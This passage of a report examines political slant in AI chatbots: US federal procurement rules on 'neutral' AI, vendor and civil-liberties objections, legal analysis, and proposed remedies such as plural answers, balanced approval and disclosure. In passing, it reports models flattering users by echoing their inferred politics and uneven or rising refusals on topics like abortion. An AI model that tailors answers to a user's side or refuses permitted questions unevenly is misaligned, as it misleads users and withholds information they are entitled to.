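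The audits that found a left lean give the order's supporters some evidence too, but none showed that developers intentionally encoded the slant, which is what the order forbids.

### Whether a contract can measure neutrality

Vendors object mainly to promising something they cannot verify. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told GSA that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are not clear enough to turn into reliable technical measures. It also said the June draft seemed contradictory because it required vendors to detect and reduce bias but appeared to forbid the filtering this might involve.

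Many companies that sell AI to the government did not develop the model. A reseller or a software firm that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it or make its developer accept federal terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another trade group, wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

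Undisclosed government tests made the problem worse, because a vendor could lose a contract over a benchmark it had never seen and then owe removal costs. The Business Software Alliance proposed using widely accepted public tests and requiring vendors to make "commercially reasonable efforts". GSA's final wording on effort is close to this proposal, but the government kept the right to use its own tests.

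Vendors have an interest in vague duties and low liability, but their complaint has some basis. The same Claude model scored very differently on Anthropic's test and on the one by Phan and colleagues, so a vendor could not tell whether its model complied if its contract required "neutrality" without naming a test.

An agency could still measure slant to some extent by using matched requests or bipartisan raters, as earlier tests did. The difficulty of measuring slant is a strong argument against penalties based on an unspecified standard, but a much weaker one against asking vendors to show the agency their test methods and results, which M-26-04 allows.

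### When the buyer lists the ideologies

The civil liberties groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argue that GSA's March draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming a viewpoint it disfavoured. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) describes the order as making companies conform to the administration's ideology.

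An official list can normalise a viewpoint even if every item on it is a contested idea that a neutral model should not promote. Suppose an official asks why Black applicants receive fewer mortgages. Possible explanations include discrimination by lenders and differences in income and credit history, and a good answer would examine the evidence for both. But the order lists "systemic racism" and no competing explanation, so a vendor can reduce the risk of a complaint by leaving out discrimination. Differences in income and credit history then look like the neutral explanation.

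If a future president instead ordered agencies to avoid models that favoured dogmas "such as colour-blindness", the vendor would have a reason to cut the second explanation. The truth-seeking principle should protect accurate evidence in both cases, but only if the people enforcing the contract apply it to findings they dislike.

The list has limited legal force because it appears in the order's statement of purpose, while the principles themselves include only the phrase "such as DEI". OMB, the Department of Energy and, from June onwards, GSA left those words out. But the order is unchanged, and the Pentagon's memo directly supports it. A cautious vendor could therefore treat the list as a guide to what the government dislikes, even if its contract never mentions DEI.

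General wording has a different weakness, because it lets whoever runs the test choose which ideas are disfavoured. In EPIC's account of a second joint comment (2026), the groups warn that undefined principles and government benchmarks could let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons. The October clause reduced this risk but did not remove it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, however, expected the scaled-back version to have "significantly fewer harmful effects".

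### Buying a product or controlling speech

Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* calls the policy top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. Rozenshtein thinks the order is probably constitutional and explains the dispute through two Supreme Court cases.

In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Court allowed the government to fund family planning services while refusing to fund those that discussed abortion, because the government could define the programme it was paying for. In *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the Court ruled that the government could not make organisations fighting HIV/AIDS pledge to oppose prostitution as a condition of funding, because the pledge applied beyond the funded programme and compelled them to adopt the government's position as their own.

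Rozenshtein groups the order with *Rust* because the order's principles describe a product. An AI company can sell a compliant model to an agency and offer the public a different one. He writes that the best reply is that this separation may be unrealistic. If a developer cannot afford to maintain two models, a condition on government sales will change the model everyone uses. That could interfere with the company's speech or the public's right to receive information.

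He gives two reasons to doubt this reply. The order targets intentional choices, which developers mostly make during fine-tuning, and tuning a separate version is easier than building a second model. Vendors can also comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing documents, so they may not have to change the model.

The second reason would not have applied to GSA's March draft, which left out the exception for accessible judgments. That draft would have been harder to defend because a flat ban puts more pressure on a company to alter its model than a duty to disclose does. The October clause is easier to defend because it requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

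Even a lawful condition can become unlawful if officials use it to punish a company. Rozenshtein notes that the government may not retaliate against contractors for their protected speech, and that the order's merits depend on the administration not using it as a "cudgel". The four groups that commented on the March draft already saw a pattern, pointing to Trump's instruction that agencies stop using Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not political slant, but it showed vendors how much government business they could lose over a disagreement.

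### Small slants in European law

The European Union regulates AI products that the public uses, not just those that governments buy. Its AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic discourse.

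Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues at Oxford argue that these laws miss small slants that accumulate. A single bullet point from the "Explain this post" button that adds a true statistic to a post about abortion does not deceive anyone or cause significant harm. If thousands of such bullet points favour the same side, the overall effect might matter, but a rule that covers only harm from a particular use would miss it.

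The argument is stronger against the AI Act's ban than against the Digital Services Act, because the duty to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act could cover an effect spread over many posts. A regulator would still need evidence of the effect among real users, which the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues do not provide.

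## Proposed safeguards: plural answers, user control and disclosure

It may be impossible to build the neutral chatbots that some laws and contracts require. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that every response to a political question favours somebody. Silence, for example, helps whichever side is already stronger, and even the aim of treating all views equally rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Biased training text and raters add to the problem. No one could confirm that a company had succeeded either, because outsiders cannot see its intentions or predict all the effects of an answer.

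This rules out perfect neutrality, but some answers can be much less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the tenant's question about rent caps.

| Level | Approximation | What the tenant gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | no answer | she learns nothing |
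| One answer | Avoidance | a definition of rent caps | it doesn't help her decide |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | the main views on caps | it is long, and someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | a one-sided answer with a label | the answer can still sway her |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | the same answer as a landlord | it ignores her circumstances |
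| One system | Reflective neutrality | an answer that matches her politics | it reinforces what she already thinks |
| One system | System transparency | a description of the model's known slants | the slants remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | a choice of chatbots with different slants | they contradict one another |

### One question through the decision tree

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree with six questions to help developers choose among the four approximations for a single answer. Suppose the tenant asks, "Should my city cap rents?"

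1. Does she want information or an opinion? She wants an opinion.
2. Does her wording force a particular viewpoint? No.
3. Do people commonly debate several answers? Yes, unlike "Should we have slavery?", which is the researchers' example of a question with little or no debate.
4. Is a balanced overview feasible? Yes, because there are only a few common positions. It would not be feasible for "Who is the best president?"

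The tree therefore leads to reasonable pluralism, and the chatbot should set out the main views. If she had asked for the case for caps, question 2 would have led to a labelled one-sided answer. The last two questions, for factual requests, are whether the facts are contested and whether the user is asking in good faith.

The factual branch is harder to apply. If she asks whether caps reduce building, someone has to decide whether economists' findings are "contested", which determines whether she gets one answer or two. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty when the question is whether humans cause climate change. A published tree would at least let critics see where the developer made the choice.

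The team also checked which approximations four models from 2024 and early 2025 already used. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checks of a small sample showed 75% agreement. The test recorded only the type of answer, so an answer with a strong argument for one side and a weak one for the other could still count as pluralistic.

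### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others. They are well placed to notice a weak version of their own argument. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal on both sides. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and bases it on Wikipedia's rule that the major participants in a dispute should be able to accept an article's account of their views.

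Suppose a developer tests three answers about rent caps.

| Answer | Approval among supporters of caps | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

The developer first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. This removes C, because both sides prefer B. The developer then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. A has a gap of 30 points and B has none, so the developer picks B, even though A's average approval is higher (65%, if the sides are equally large).

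Under this rule, equality can require a large loss of approval in one group for a small gain in the other. B would also beat an answer with 80% approval among supporters of caps and 59% among opponents, although choosing B would lower supporters' approval by 20 points and raise opponents' by one.

Stray considered and rejected the simpler goal of training a chatbot never to change anyone's mind. Such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments from users, or even lie to them, whenever the truth might persuade them.

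*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a later study that Stray co-led, tested the idea. Participants rated the models' default answers, one-sided answers written by GPT-5.4, and balanced answers that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the balanced answers averaged 0.68 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 with the side they supported and less than 0.5 with the other. Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind did so on more than three.

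On average, partisans rated balanced answers less than a tenth of the scale below answers that agreed with them, so a company could probably offer balanced answers without driving users away. The gap was much larger on some issues, at 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 for liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these larger gaps to people who disliked seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

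This safeguard addresses omission and loaded wording, because people on the neglected side can rate an answer lower for either. The evidence for it is better than for most of the other safeguards because thousands of people rated real answers, but all of them were in the United States, and each read only one answer per issue. The study did not train a model to produce such answers.

### Choosing the sides and handling facts

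Someone has to decide which groups' approval counts. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that affect many people, and estimates that testing more than three to five groups may be impractical. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a rule for identifying the groups from survey data. If there is room for k sides in a population of n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should be represented. In a survey of 1,000 residents with room for four sides, a group of 250 who want public housing instead of caps would be guaranteed a place, but a group of 200 would not.

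The rule measures how many people hold a view, not how good their reasons are, so a sound proposal with few supporters could be left out. Stray also warns that someone could plant text in the training data to make a position look more popular than it is. Still, a rule like this would be better than assuming every dispute is between Democrats and Republicans. In the study, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide.

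Maximum equal approval can favour a vague answer over a plain statement of a well-established fact when one side rejects that fact. For example, the plain statement might get 20% approval from that side and 90% from the other, while the vague answer gets 55% from each.

In the extreme case of a flat earth, Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a chatbot to hedge with every user, but that it should give a flat-earther the best arguments for both views, in the hope that the evidence for a round earth will persuade them. If an important policy depended on the question, he would consider showing both to everyone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* predicts that the method will encourage accuracy, because each side will mark down misleading arguments from the other. The study covers 20 issues that all depend on values, and leaves this prediction for future research. The prediction also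 doesn't account for people who sincerely believe the false claim and would mark down the correction.

### Covering the range of views

Overton pluralism instead aims for one answer to cover the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time. An answer can be measured by its coverage, the share of reasonable views it includes, and its validity, the share of its views that are reasonable.

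Suppose people hold five defensible views on rent caps, and an answer presents three of them plus a fourth view that hardly anybody holds. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Adding the two missing views would raise coverage to 5/5 and validity to 5/6. Adding two more fringe views instead would leave coverage at 3/5 and cut validity to 3/6, so a developer who measured only coverage would not notice the change.

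Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench to test how well AI answers cover different groups' views. They gave each of 1,208 Americans three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, so the researchers did not have to define the sides in advance. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

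On gun control, this produced six groups. An answer that represented only people who wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score 0.66 on a second version of the score, which weights each group by its size.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that covered one view on each question would have scored 0.169, so the models typically covered a little over two. On the weighted version they averaged 0.48, below the 0.524 they would have scored by satisfying only the largest group each time.

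These low scores do not prove that the answers left views out. A gun owner whose opinion gets one sentence in a long answer may not feel "mostly represented", even if the sentence is fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also criticises the score for not penalising answers that add more and more views, although long answers are harder to read and people may dislike seeing their opponents' case.

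Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with the partisan slant American raters had perceived in seven of the same models. Raters tended to perceive more slant in the models with wider coverage. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison illustrates how a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting most views. A developer who trained only for low perceived slant might therefore encourage omission.

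Repeating a survey of this size for every new model would be slow, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. The predicted ratings put the models in much the same order as the actual ratings (a rank correlation of 0.88). Asking an AI model to count the views in an answer would be riskier, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion.

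### Training for coverage

Ordinary alignment training may already broaden individual answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that this training produces longer answers, each combining information that the base model would have spread over several. A tuned model that gives nearly everyone the same answer may therefore still include the other views in that answer.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a model directly to cover multiple perspectives. It starts from a collection of 218,000 social situations with several perspectives on each, removes near-duplicates and ensures that every situation has at least five perspectives. During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each with a list of perspectives and a readable summary. A smaller model matches the listed perspectives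 one to one with the reference perspectives, so two paraphrases of the same view cannot both count.

The reward is mainly a weighted sum of the share of reference perspectives that the answer covers and the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another. Correct formatting adds a small bonus. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely.

Training raised the average score of a small Qwen model with three billion parameters from 16.6 to 46.7. Explicitly asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised it only to 27.2. The trained model's accuracy was also 37.4% higher, in relative terms, than that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-20B.

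The reward does not penalise a model for inventing views. In the rent example, an answer with four distinct views, three of them among the five references, gets 0.6 for coverage and 1.0 for distinctness. If the model adds another distinct view that nobody holds, both scores stay the same, while validity falls from 3/4 to 3/5. An AI model wrote the references and people only reviewed them afterwards, so a model that covers them all may still miss what people actually think.

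Plural answers address omission, and they also address unattributed claims if they make clear who holds each view. They don't help a user whose request the chatbot refuses. Research on plural answers is at an early stage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed 70 works and found four that tied Overton pluralism to the views of a defined human population. None of the four did so separately by country or social group.

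### Letting users choose a perspective

Wu and Bodhwani found far more work on steerable models, which adopt a perspective the user specifies. The tenant could ask for the view of a tenants' union, then that of a small landlord. This addresses the hidden default directly, because a user who has chosen a perspective knows there are others. It would also reduce uneven refusals if the model were equally willing to take every side.

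Researchers usually test whether the model represents the chosen perspective faithfully. A change in the answer is not enough to show that, because a model asked to write as a landlord may produce a stereotype. Overall averages can hide such errors. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy, and a model reverses the two figures. It still predicts correctly that 50% of the whole population is in favour, although it is wrong about both groups.

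The other risk is flattery. Even if the tenant never chooses a perspective, the chatbot may infer one when she mentions that she rents, and give her mostly arguments for rent caps. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions, and found that the models covered less of that range once a user's belief was revealed. Fisher and colleagues list mirroring the user's politics among their approximations of neutrality, but concede that it fails their own standard of fairness and may reduce people's exposure to opposing views.

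A safer design would give everyone the same plural answer by default, adopt a perspective only on request, and display the chosen perspective next to the answer. This would prevent people from mistaking their own side for the whole debate, though they could still choose to hear only that side. Only an experiment with real users could show whether such a setting would change what they believe, because tests of how faithfully a model plays a role don't measure users' beliefs.

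### Public input into the rules

Users could also have a say earlier, when developers write the principles for alignment training. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained a model on the result. The project addressed a basic cause of normalisation, which is that a few employees decide what counts as harmful or fair.

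Rules chosen by the public do not guarantee plural answers, though. If 60% of voters backed a principle that chatbots should describe rent caps as protection for families, the rule would be democratic but would still make one side's wording the default. Fisher and colleagues list majority bias among the problems with democratic methods, along with cost and changing social norms. Other researchers have proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a training method meant to address majority bias by guaranteeing every group a minimum level of satisfaction.

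Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that neither project's evaluation directly measured whether the model represented more viewpoints. Their own benchmark could now be used to measure this. Its method of grouping people by their votes comes from Polis, the online public consultation platform that Anthropic had used to collect principles.

### Disclosure and outside checks

Disclosure leaves the slant in place but tells users about it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for each model. It would show economic and social leanings separately, list likely sources of bias such as the training data and the make-up of the rating teams, and have versions for different countries and languages. Companies would also publish their system prompts and bias test results. The researchers leave open who should decide what goes on the label, and a developer that chose its own tests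 could choose flattering ones.

A label on the model may be too general for someone reading one answer about rent. The Oversight Board proposes telling users when a law or government request has shaped an answer, which is more specific and could extend to company policy. A note might read, "Our rules require the chatbot to follow expert consensus on this topic". The company's software, rather than the model, should add the note whenever the rule applies, because models often explain their own behaviour unreliably. Fisher and colleagues warn that asking a model to analyse its own bias could even amplify it.

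Knowing about a slant does not cancel its effect. Fisher and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which far-left and far-right chatbots could influence people who knew about the bias. Readers may also not guess what a published instruction does, as with X's "Explain this post" prompt.

Published rules are therefore most useful to people who can test them. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and that US federal contracts can require system prompts and bias tests. A dated log of every policy change would also help auditors a good deal. AI Watchman has shown that regular outside audits of refusals are feasible, but its researchers could only guess why refusals on abortion had increased.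 With a log, they could have checked whether OpenAI had changed a rule that week, then used paired prompts to see whether the change affected both sides equally.

Because some companies will not cooperate and some governments may be responsible for the slant, Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests that can be run on a finished model without the developer's help. The tests should cover political disputes around the world, measure authoritarian tendencies as well as left-right slant, and change as public debate changes. Passing could earn a company a certificate that helps it compete. Ball and Hackemann also want schools to teach people to recognise manipulation by AI, and researchers to discuss the possible misuse of their methods more honestly in their papers.

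### Competing models

Knowing a model's slant is of little use to someone with no alternative, so Ball and Hackemann also want governments to prevent monopolies and dependence on a single country's models. They compare the result to journalism, where readers can find different views in different newspapers even though no single paper is neutral. Fisher and colleagues add that users need to know each model's leanings to choose sensibly.

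The evidence suggests that competition has limited benefits. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of their eight models had represented it, coverage rose from 0.41 for the best single model to 0.687. Nearly a third of the views were still missing, and a user would have had to read eight answers to reach that coverage. *POW* (2025) found that some developers' models expressed a wider range of political views than others, but that most seemed unable to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Each additional model may also add less than the one before. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, pooled the output of five open models on creative tasks and found that each additional model covered fewer new kinds of human response. The result might differ for political questions, but developers who train on similar data have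 the same reason to converge.

Stray warns that a market of slanted chatbots sends citizens into "congenial filter bubbles", and argues that no company can work out the right stance on every dispute in every country. He cites research in which the answer to whether Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to Armenia or Azerbaijan depended on which country's language the user wrote in. Few users would think to check the answer in a second language or with a second chatbot, so most would accept the first one they got.
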